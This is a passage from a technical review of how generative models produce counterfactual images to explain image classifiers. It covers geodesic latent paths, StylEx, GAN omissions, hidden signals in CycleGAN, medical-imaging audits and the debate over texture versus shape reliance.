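Zaher and colleagues say the straight line fails because the generator distorts distances. Equal steps in the latent code produce very unequal changes in the image, so a straight line in latent space can correspond to a long detour among the images. Their measurements on animal faces support this. On LPIPS, a perceptual distance scale, neighbouring images on a straight path differed by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.07 on their geodesic between the same two images. The average distance from an original image to its final counterfactual was 0.24. Neighbouring images on the straight path therefore typically differed more than the two ends of the path did, and the classifier's score could rise and fall along it simply because of the detour.

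The full method starts with a straight line from the code of the input image to the code of a real image of the target class, then adjusts this path in two phases. In the first, which lasts 200 updates, both ends stay fixed while the codes in between move to reduce the sum of the squared changes in the robust features from each picture to the next. This sum is smallest when the path is short and its steps are equal. In the second, which lasts 300 updates, the far end can move too, and a term whose weight grows fivefold every 50 updates keeps it in the target class. At regular intervals, the method also cuts the path off at whichever picture with the target label is closest to the input, and inserts new codes to restore the number of steps.

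The choice of starting image from the target class mattered little. When Zaher and colleagues ran the search from 15 different dogs for each cat, the resulting pictures differed from one another only about a fifth as much as randomly chosen dogs do. The number of steps mattered more, since paths of three or five steps made large visible jumps, while going beyond ten brought little improvement. A ten-step path took 3.4 minutes for a 512 by 512 image on one H100 graphics processor.

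The comparison with other searches is useful for anyone who treats a crossing as an explanation. The semantic margin in the table below is computed with a separate robust network. It is the average distance from a counterfactual to the 16 nearest training images of other classes, minus the average distance to the 16 nearest of the target class. A positive value means the counterfactual resembles the target class more than the other classes.

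| Search on animal faces | How it chooses its steps | Decisions flipped | Mean semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Follows the score, with a penalty on pixel change | 98% | −0.48 |
| VSGD | Follows the score alone | 92% | −0.14 |
| RSGD | Follows the score, corrected for pixel distance | 96% | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | Follows the score, corrected for distance in the classifier's features | 94% | 0.05 |
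| Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics | Shortens a path in robust features | 95% | 0.74 |

All five searches crossed the boundary almost every time. REVISE crossed it most often, but its pictures resembled the target class least. Many of the failures were adversarial examples. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a path shows anything meaningful about the classes.

The size of the new method's advantage is somewhat uncertain. The method optimizes distances in one robust network, and the semantic margin measures distances in another, so this measure probably favors it. Zaher and colleagues also wrote their own GAN versions of RSGD and RSGD-C, the two methods of Pegios and colleagues. They acknowledge that their metric is most trustworthy when the generator and the robust network handle similar images, and that no metric can fully compensate for a generator's badly distorted latent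 space.

### Choosing the scores first

Another solution is to space the pictures by the classifier's score. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN that takes an image and a target classifier score and produces a variation of the image meant to receive that score. Raising the target in steps gives a series that moves gradually from the original class to its opposite. *Explaining in Style* (2021) also gives its generator the intended classifier output, but its explanations come from editing one attribute at a time.

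The generator may not produce an image with the requested score, so Singla and colleagues compared the requested scores with the scores the classifier gave. If the two agree, the generator can reach every level of the score for that image. If an image requested at 0.5 scores 0.9, the series has skipped the boundary region, and its middle image is not a borderline case.

In a series that works perfectly, the score rises in equal steps by design, so its curve doesn't show how sharp the boundary is, and any evidence of that has to come from the pictures. If the pictures for 0.4 and 0.6 look very different, crossing the boundary along the generator's route took a large change, although a shorter route may exist. Because the classifier's output guides the training, the generator may also learn changes that move the score without meaning much to a person. The requested and obtained scores can match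 even when this happens.

In other series, the horizontal axis is a weight used in the search. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* turns normal chest X-rays into abnormal ones by searching the 100-dimensional latent space of an autoencoder. The search has one weight for resemblance to the original and another for the desired prediction, and gradually lowering the first produces the series. The pictures are meant to show disease getting worse, but equal changes in that weight need not produce equal changes in severity or in the score.

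### The learned boundary and the true boundary

Even a carefully measured curve locates only the boundary that the classifier learned. The true boundary, where a competent person would stop calling a digit an 8 and start calling it a 6, may be somewhere else. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LeapFactual* that searches normally stop just after the learned boundary, so a picture that the classifier labels "6" may lack the features of a real 6.

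Cao and colleagues produced counterfactual images of galaxies and tested them on two classifiers that sort galaxy photographs into ten kinds. The weaker classifier, trained on a fifth of the training data, was right about 81 percent of the time, and the stronger one, trained on all of it, about 85 percent. The counterfactual images were meant to change the weaker classifier's decision to a chosen class. It assigned 98 percent of them to that class, but the stronger classifier assigned only 47 percent to it.

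A VAE generated the pictures, and a flow-matching model, trained to remove the information about one class from a code and add information about another, moved the codes. Cao and colleagues kept adding information about the target class after the decision had flipped. With 25 such additions, the stronger classifier assigned 82 percent of the pictures to the target class, while the weak one still assigned 96 percent to it. The pictures also became less like the originals, as their structural similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.74, where 1 means identical.

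Retraining gave a second kind of evidence that many of the ordinary counterfactuals had the wrong labels. When Cao and colleagues added them to the weak classifier's training data under their new labels, its accuracy fell from 81.1 to 79.7 percent. Adding the improved counterfactuals raised it to 82.4 percent.

The stronger classifier misclassifies about 15 percent of real galaxies, so the 47 percent figure is a rough estimate of how many pictures had really changed class. The improved pictures better show what a galaxy of the target class looks like, but they are a poorer guide to where the weak classifier's boundary lies because they are well beyond it.

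In a separate test on handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues found that an ordinary search through a VAE's codes reached the requested class 83 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for their method. They attribute the difference to vanishing gradients, which stop the search on plateaus where the slope is almost zero. A search that finds no crossing may therefore have stalled before reaching a boundary that is within the generator's range.

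Other classifiers can help interpret a curve when no expert is available to label the pictures. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes such a test on tissue images, using a diffusion model rather than a GAN or VAE. The experimenters strengthened each edit in stages and scored the edited images with three independently trained classifiers for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. All three scores shifted in the intended direction. This makes it less likely that the edits exploited a quirk of one classifier, although classifiers trained on the same collection of slides can make the same mistakes.

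### When several attributes change together

A crossing shows that something in the picture changed the decision, but the picture usually changes in several ways at once. Blond hair and heavy makeup often occur together in photographs of celebrities, so a generator trained on such photographs tends to add makeup when the code moves towards blond hair. The score curve then shows the combined effect of both changes.

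Suppose that hair and makeup each increase by 1 unit along a path, and the logit rises by 3. If the two effects simply add up, the weights a for hair and b for makeup satisfy

a + b = 3.

Weights of 3 and 0 fit this equation, as do 0 and 3, or 1 and 2. More pictures along the same path won't help, because hair and makeup keep changing in the same proportion. A second path with a different proportion does help. If hair changes by 1 and makeup by only 0.2, and the logit rises by 1.4, then

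a + 0.2b = 1.4.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8b = 1.6, so b = 2 and a = 1.

This works in practice only if the two paths differ enough. If makeup had changed by 0.95 on the second path, an error of 0.1 in the measured rise would shift the estimate of b by 2, as much as the whole effect. With a change of 0.2, the same error shifts it by only 0.125.

The calculation also assumes that the effects add up. Suppose makeup has an extra effect c when the hair is blond, so that the logit rises by a × hair + b × makeup + c × hair × makeup. The two paths then give a = 1 and b + c = 2. Makeup might raise the score by 2 on its own, or it might have no effect without blond hair. A third path that changes only makeup would separate the two possibilities, if the generator can produce one. Even then, an unmeasured attribute, such as lighting, could account for part of the rise.

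Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with StyleGAN2 in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. They trained a small network to shift a latent code so that a face gains or loses a chosen attribute, and used it to explain a classifier that labels celebrity faces as attractive or not. They gave each of six attributes (blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness) two scores. The probability of sufficiency is the share of "not attractive" faces that become "attractive" when the attribute changes, and the probability of necessity is the share of "attractive" faces that lose that label when it changes.

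On 200 generated faces, adding heavy makeup or youth scored highest as sufficient for gaining the label, and avoiding baldness and a moustache scored highest as necessary for keeping it. Other attributes often changed along with the chosen one, which Alipour and colleagues consider an advantage because it keeps the faces realistic. That is reasonable for estimating how the classifier would treat a typical person with blond hair, but the score for blond hair may include some of the effect of makeup, which makes it harder to tell whether the classifier uses hair colour. The calculation assumes that the six attributes are independent, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate the attributes' effects.

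In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton and colleagues moved a GAN's codes along directions associated with other face attributes and recorded how a smiling classifier's score changed. A change in the score is evidence of bias only if the edit doesn't alter the smile itself, so an edit that changes the makeup, for example, has to leave the mouth the same.

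Balakrishnan and colleagues went further in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020), which tests classifiers that label gender. They adjusted each latent direction to reduce its effect on other attributes, aiming for paths that change hair, for example, but barely change makeup. They then generated grids of matched faces, called transects, and asked people to judge each face's attributes, so that the analysis did not depend on the edits having worked as intended. They found biases linked to hair length, age and facial hair, whereas a conventional comparison of photographs had suggested a bias linked to skin colour. Using human judgments is better than trusting the name of a direction, but they cover only the attributes that people are asked about.

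Generators trained on the classes themselves have a related problem. *GANterfactual* considers a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that learn to translate images from one group into another, such as from healthy to diseased. The translation may change every feature that distinguishes the groups. If a classifier uses only some of those features, its decision will still flip, but the image will also contain changes that did not affect the decision.

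### Whether boundary-crossing paths help people predict a classifier

If a path explains a classifier, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the classifier's decisions on other inputs. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using film reviews and tables of census data. The study used no images, so it is only indirect evidence about latent traversals.

One kind of traversal starts from an input, finds a nearby one that has the opposite decision and differs by only a few edits, and shows those edits one at a time with the model's score after each. The next edit is always the one that changes the score least. Large changes therefore tend to come late, and a sudden jump at the end of the path may reflect this ordering more than the shape of the boundary.

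The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They predicted the model's decisions before and after seeing explanations, on inputs chosen so that guessing the correct label would not help. Their average accuracy beforehand was 62.7 percent for reviews and 70.7 percent for census data. After they saw boundary-crossing paths, it fell by 1.9 percentage points for reviews (95 percent confidence interval about ±13 points) and rose by 5.3 points for census data (about ±10 points). Neither change was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough that the paths could have helped substantially on either task or hurt substantially on reviews.

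One of their examples suggests why a path may not help. The model had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the path reached a negative rating by changing three words, including "bittersweet" to "sappy". The participants then had to predict the rating of a variation that called the film "teary". The path had shown them one place where the decision changes, but it gave them no way to know which side of the boundary the new sentence was on.

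## Objects and details the generator does not draw

A GAN trained on photographs of churches can produce convincing pictures while hardly ever drawing a person. Researchers call this mode dropping or mode collapse. It cannot be detected from a single picture, because many real photographs of churches have no people in them either. When a GAN leaves content out, a latent traversal cannot reveal that a classifier relies on it.

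### Why the training objective tolerates omissions

The discriminator's training raises the GAN's objective, and the generator's training lowers it. The generator can influence the objective only through the pictures it draws, so drawing a person badly raises the objective directly. Leaving people out has a weaker, indirect effect because pictures without people become slightly too common, which gives the discriminator weak evidence that such pictures are generated.

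Suppose that one photograph in ten contains a person. The best possible discriminator takes an image's probability among real photographs and divides it by the sum of its probabilities among real and generated ones. Against this discriminator, the objective has these values:

| What the generator does | Value of the objective |
|---|---|
| Reproduces all photographs in the right proportions | −1.386 |
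| Never draws people, but reproduces the other photographs in the right proportions | −1.314 |
| Draws people in one picture in ten, always badly enough for the discriminator to notice | −1.248 |

The generator's loss is lower when it leaves people out than when it draws them badly. Drawing them perfectly would lower the loss further, but a generator that learns gradually has to draw people badly first, and training may push it back to leaving them out. The pressure to add people is also weak, because the discriminator gives pictures without people a 0.47 probability of being real, close to the 0.5 it would give if the generator were perfect.

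VAE training penalizes omissions more directly, because it compares every training image with its reconstruction. But a small object covers few pixels, so blurring it away adds little to the reconstruction error.

### People, cars and fences missing from generated scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured what GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches leave out. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real photographs. They then compared the average area each kind of object covered in the two sets.

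Progressive GAN drew too few people, cars and fences in its churches, and too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in its bedrooms. The newer StyleGAN drew beds, curtains and cushions in about the right amounts, but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues combined these differences from real photographs into a single distance, which was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's error was well above the sampling noise.

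These averages don't show what happens to a particular person or fence, so Bau and colleagues took photographs containing the missing objects and looked for the closest picture the GAN could make. If an ordinary search over latent codes finds only pictures without the person, the GAN may still be able to draw that person, because the search may have missed the right code. When they tried such searches on a 15-layer Progressive GAN's own pictures, the reconstructions were poor, even though a perfect code must exist for each picture.

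They therefore searched for the input to the generator's later layers instead of the code at the start. The later layers can make every picture that the whole generator can make, plus others, because their input no longer has to come from the early layers. If the later layers can't draw an object, the whole generator can't either. The method has three steps:

1. An encoder, trained one layer at a time, estimates the photograph's latent code.
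2. The early layers turn this code into a first guess at the later layers' input.
3. A search adjusts that input until the output is as close as possible to the photograph, with a penalty for moving far from the guess.

On the GAN's own pictures, this method was more than 99 percent accurate. On photographs, it reproduced much of the scene but dropped large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. The GAN drew the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than drawing distorted people. It also turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

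The reconstructions are strong evidence that the generator leaves things out, but they do not prove it for every photograph. Bau and colleagues measured the 99 percent accuracy on generated pictures, and the search may do worse on photographs, partly because of its penalty. But the object counts do not depend on this search, and they also show that the generator draws too few people.

A classifier might separate busy churches from quiet ones by looking for people. In a traversal with this GAN, people would hardly ever appear, so the score might stay at "quiet" throughout, and the researcher could easily conclude that the classifier ignores people. Rarity alone doesn't predict which objects a generator will leave out, since the church GAN rarely drew people even though they are more common than fountains in the training photographs. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

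### StylEx trains the generator with the classifier

One remedy is to train the generator using the classifier it is meant to explain. *Explaining in Style* does this with StylEx, a system whose encoder, StyleGAN2-based generator and discriminator are trained together, using information from the classifier.

StylEx conditions its generator on the classifier's output C(x) for a photograph x. The encoder turns x into a latent code w, which is a list of numbers, and StylEx appends C(x) to it. The generator converts the combined list into a longer list of numbers called style coordinates, which control its layers. Because every style coordinate is computed partly from C(x), the coordinates are more likely to represent features that affect the classifier.

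The other is a classifier loss. The generator produces a reconstruction x′ of each photograph, and the loss compares the classifier's probabilities for the two:

L = Σₖ C(x′)ₖ log(C(x′)ₖ / C(x)ₖ),

where k runs over the classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the probabilities match. If the classifier gives a photograph a 95 percent probability of disease but gives its reconstruction only 5 percent, the loss is about 2.65. A generator that leaves out the signs of disease therefore pays for it, even if its pictures look perfectly realistic. The remaining losses reward realism, resemblance to the photograph in pixels and in perceptual distance, and a reconstruction from which the encoder recovers the same code.

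After training, a search called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter most. To explain the class "sick" for a leaf classifier, it starts with images that the classifier labels "healthy" and proceeds as follows:

1. It raises and lowers each style coordinate in turn, generates the new picture, and records how much the logit for "sick" changes.
2. It averages these changes over all the images and discards any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
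3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. It removes the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

AttFind stops searching when it has enough coordinates or no images are left. Removing images during the search lets it find cues that matter only for some of them. It also discards any coordinate that pushes the classifier toward the same label whether raised or lowered, but a classifier may respond this way to a real cue. If a classifier labelled X-rays "abnormal" when they were either too dark or too bright, AttFind could discard the coordinate for brightness.

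To explain a single image, StylEx can show the coordinates with the largest individual effects. It can also change several coordinates together, adding the most influential remaining one at each step until the classifier's decision flips.

### When no flip is found

*Explaining in Style* includes an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. The experimenters ran AttFind on a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier, and on the full StylEx generator. For each generator, they changed up to ten attributes in 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted the images whose classification flipped.

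| Classifier | Flipped without classifier-specific training | Flipped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Retina: diabetic macular oedema or not | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plants: healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The retinal result is the clearest example. Without information from the classifier, the generator drew only healthy eyes, so the search found no diseased eyes and no flip. The generator caused this failure, since the classifier was at least 95 percent accurate on test images and the full StylEx generator flipped every decision. A researcher with only the first generator might have wrongly concluded that nothing in the picture could change the classifier's decision.

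For faces, the extra training made almost no difference. Glasses and facial hair are large features that an ordinary GAN draws anyway, whereas signs of retinal disease can be small and local. The ablation removed the conditioning and the classifier loss together, so it doesn't show how much each helps.

A search can also fail with a suitable generator if it uses too few attributes or chooses them poorly. Changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the cat and dog images, but changing forty flipped it on 94 percent. An earlier method selects the style coordinates whose values differ most between labelled groups, without testing their effect on the classifier. With a standard StyleGAN2, it flipped 16.9 percent of the perceived-age decisions, compared with 93.0 percent for AttFind.

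### Matching the score with a different cue

The classifier loss ensures that a reconstruction gets a similar score, but the score may have a different cause. Suppose a classifier's logit is

4a + 100b − 2,

where a is the visible size of a lesion and b is the strength of a faint pattern across the image. A photograph with a lesion of size 1 and no pattern has a logit of 2. A generated picture with no lesion and a pattern of strength 0.04 also has a logit of 2, so the classifier loss is zero. A traversal that increased b would then flip the decision without showing the lesion that the classifier relies on in photographs.

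StylEx's other losses work against such a substitution, since the reconstruction should resemble the photograph and the discriminator may detect the pattern. However, leaving out a tiny lesion barely changes the overall resemblance. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of StylEx that also encourages the classifier's internal activations to match between the photograph and the reconstruction. This requirement is stricter, but it still compares the two images only as the classifier processes them.

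There is good evidence that generators trained through another network can hide signals in their pictures. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps back into photographs. Training rewarded realistic maps and penalized the difference between a photograph x and its recovered version G(F(x)).

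The recovered photographs contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, they found faint variations in areas that had looked plain.

Chu and colleagues then added noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3/256 of the brightness range disrupted the recovered photographs almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression prevented the recovery. Noise that varied more smoothly across the map had little effect. So most of the hidden information was in high-frequency content, meaning very small differences between nearby pixels. They could also make G produce almost any chosen photograph from almost any map by adding a faint signal to the map.

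The training objective explains why this happens. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden details doesn't contain enough information to recover the original photograph. Hiding the missing details in the map reduces the recovery loss while keeping the map normal-looking enough to pass the discriminator. As G adapted to this hidden signal during training, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to control G's output.

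A hidden signal is less likely in StylEx, because its classifier is already trained and doesn't adapt to a hidden code as G does. StylEx also compares each generated image directly with the photograph, whereas a map has to lose most of the photograph's visible detail. But the classifier doesn't need to adapt, since adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers already respond to faint patterns. StylEx also trains its encoder alongside the generator to recover a code from the generated picture, so those two networks could develop a hidden signal of their own. Chu and colleagues showed that training of this kind can produce hidden signals, but they did not test whether StylEx's pictures contain them.

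The user study in *Explaining in Style* shows that the edits make changes people can recognize. After seeing two examples of an attribute, participants matched further animations to it with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. A different group described attributes in their own words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the main attribute of the perceived-age classifier. These results don't show whether the glasses changed the classifier's score or a fainter change in the image did so at the same time.

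A simple check is to add slight noise to an edited picture, or compress it, and score it again. If the classifier's decision no longer flips, a hidden signal may have caused the flip, although noise and compression also damage genuine fine texture. Making the same visible change in real photographs, where possible, is more informative.

### Diffusion models widen the range of attributes

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, criticize StylEx for finding a limited set of attributes and possibly missing others that strongly affect the classifier. They also object that it needs a new GAN for every classifier, that a person has to name each attribute, and that it works on single subjects such as faces or leaves but not on whole scenes.

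DiffEx uses a text-to-image diffusion model rather than a GAN or VAE. A vision-language model first examines sample images and lists attributes from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". The diffusion model adds each attribute to a set of images, and the classifier scores the results. DiffEx keeps the general attributes with the highest average scores and tries their more specific versions, keeping only those that raise the score further. For leaves, it found attributes such as vein colour, while StylEx mainly found general ones such as the leaf's base colour. For retinas, it added macular holes, small breaks at the centre of the retina.

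The criticism is fair, since StylEx can report only what varies in its GAN's pictures. DiffEx instead tests only the attributes on the list, and it drops a specific attribute if the general one above it scores poorly. A cue with no ordinary name, such as a slight pattern left by a scanner, would probably not be on the list. The diffusion model must also be able to draw the attribute without changing much else.

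*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate method with the same name. It too uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN or VAE, but it keeps StylEx's conditioning and classifier loss. Another network learns latent directions that produce distinct changes, and the method ranks these directions by their effect on the classifier.

The classifiers were 99.5 percent accurate on reconstructed faces, 100 percent on one set of reconstructed cell images and 95 percent on another. Bourou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reconstructions contain no adversarial artifacts that could alter the decisions. This doesn't follow, because training explicitly rewarded reconstructions that keep the original score, so an artifact that helped preserve the score would also raise the accuracy.

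Bourou and colleagues' evidence from cell biology is better. One data set shows cells treated with nocodazole, a drug that scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus. Moving an image towards "treated" scattered the Golgi apparatus, and moving it towards "untreated" gathered it. They confirmed the drug's effect in real images with separate measuring software, so the generated change matches a real difference between the groups and could plausibly be the classifier's cue. But all the directions they found in this data set showed the same change, so they would have missed any other cue the classifier used.

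Medical researchers are also adopting diffusion models. *PRISM* (Havaei) describes a 2025 system that uses a language-guided diffusion model, rather than a GAN or VAE, to show how a patient's chest X-ray might look without a particular disease.

### What doctors recognized in generated medical images

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Medical specialists, social scientists and engineers looked at pictures in which one attribute at a time increased or decreased. They described each change and discussed why it might affect the classifier.

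Doctors already associate many of the attributes with the conditions, which makes those attributes useful checks. The specialists recognized spoke-shaped opacities in the lens for cataracts, narrower arteries in the retina for high blood pressure, and an enlarged left side of the heart for abnormal chest X-rays.

Other attributes pointed to peculiarities of the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so the panel suspected the classifier had picked up this association. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier labelled it abnormal. The panel suggested the cause might be portable X-ray machines, which produce more variable images and are often used for sicker patients.

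Some effects were the opposite of what was expected. A pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. The position of the collarbone also affected a classifier that predicted race from X-rays in the opposite direction from what the panel expected, and the panel could not fully explain why.

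In other cases, the experts could see that something changed but could not clearly describe or explain it. Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses, since the method doesn't establish what causes the association in patients. They also warn that StyleGAN can perform poorly on photographs that vary widely in background, lighting and camera position, such as clinical photographs of skin.

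In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They adapted the GAN method of Singla and colleagues, which produces an image for a requested classifier score. In the original method, the discriminator compares a generated image with real images that have similar scores. This can encourage the generator to make changes that are typical of those images but irrelevant to the classifier. To remove this incentive, DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare each generated image with real images of any score.

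For each photograph, the GAN produced one version that a classifier labelled benign and another that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists described the differences without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. The most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. The two also noted irregular pigment networks and the number of colours. But some differences were in the surrounding skin, including hair, skin grooves and an overall pink tint, and these affected the classifiers differently.

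DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint outside the GAN by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images with a formula and scoring them again. Pinker images looked more benign to the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant to the one in the Scanoma app, as the GAN's pictures had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than a generated image alone, because the altered images kept everything else in the photographs. They could not run this test on most of the other attributes, because no reliable tool could change a pigment network, for example, without changing anything else.

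DeGrave and colleagues used a generator similar to CycleGAN's, and its training also rewarded recovering the original image from the altered one, the kind of reward that led to hidden signals in the maps. They reduced the weight of this reward from 100 to 3 to allow more visible changes, which probably makes hidden signals less likely but doesn't rule them out. Retraining the GAN gave the same visible attributes, so they were not an accident of one training run, but two GANs trained in the same way can still omit the same things.

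The selection of images limits the audit too. DeGrave and colleagues kept a photograph only if its altered versions produced the intended decisions for all five classifiers and had no obvious visual faults. The classifiers might have relied on other cues in the photographs on which the GAN failed.

In the selected images, darker surrounding skin often raised the classifiers' malignancy scores, but the GAN may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so the images could not show which of the two mattered. The audit also provides little evidence about features that are rare in the images examined. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed, so they may have missed a subtle change with a large effect on the score.

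## Texture and fine detail lost between the photograph and the generated image

A generator can put every object in the right place and still render their textures incorrectly. Skin may come out too smooth, or a faint grid may cover a plain wall. People hardly notice such errors, but a classifier may respond to them and so score the generated copy differently from the photograph before the traversal begins. This matters only if classifiers use fine detail, and researchers have disputed for years whether they do.

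### Whether classifiers rely on texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known case that image classifiers rely on texture. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9 percent of those from the CNN ResNet-50 matched the texture, while 95.9 percent of those from people matched the shape.

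The preference for texture depended on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every training photograph with that of a random painting, a ResNet-50 trained on the resulting images chose the shape in 81 percent of these answers, up from 22 percent.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict experiment. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so an "elephant" answer need not come from texture alone. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered a larger area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

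Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet manage well without texture in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree. To measure reliance, they weakened one kind of cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and recorded how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
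- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
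|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy on images with weakened texture but only 28 percent on images with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence in some networks. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, came closest to the human results.

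However, the filter removed only part of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that a nearly identical setting left 55 percent of the local variation in brightness and 49 percent of the high-frequency energy. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid reduced their combined measure of shape to 18 percent. The filter therefore removed about half of the texture, while shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape, and the gap between 80 and 28 percent partly reflects this difference. The 80 percent figure also doesn't show what would happen if a generator removed fine texture altogether.

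Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match changes to texture and shape by how much information about the category they destroyed. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how far apart the 16 categories were relative to the spread within each category. They used the drop in this ratio after the images were altered to estimate the information lost. They then compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape. When the two lowered the ratio by similar amounts, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur.

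This result reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but like theirs, it depends on which alterations were chosen. Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as texture, so some of the loss may come from changes to shape. The hand-designed features may also miss damage that would affect a trained network.

The original cue-conflict test has other problems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the textures in the test's images. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the researchers' new set of images. They also point out that a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent.

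For a traversal, whether the generator reproduces a cue matters more than whether the cue counts as texture or local shape. ResNet-50 kept 64 percent of its accuracy under one of Jiang and colleagues' blur settings. VAEs typically produce blurry images, so this result roughly indicates how a blurry generator could affect an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

### High-frequency cues

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. The Fourier transform measures the strength of each. High-frequency content, the fine end of this range, only partly overlaps with texture, because the crisp outline of a shape also has a lot of it and a texture such as wide zebra stripes has much less.

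In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split small photographs into a coarse part and a fine part and gave each to a ResNet-18. In the eight examples they show, the network recognized the original and the fine part, which is barely visible to a person, but misclassified the coarse part, which looks almost the same as the original. These examples show that a network can follow detail that people overlook, but not that it usually does. Networks trained only on the coarse parts scored 75 percent on ordinary test images, while those trained only on the fine parts scored 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes.

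Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy reached 50 percent when only high-frequency content nearly invisible to people remained, and was above 30 percent when only blobs of colour remained. Both high and low frequencies therefore contain useful information about the class. They also added single wave patterns of fixed strength to unfiltered photographs. All but the lowest-frequency patterns disrupted an ordinary network, so it does respond to fine detail when coarse detail is also available.

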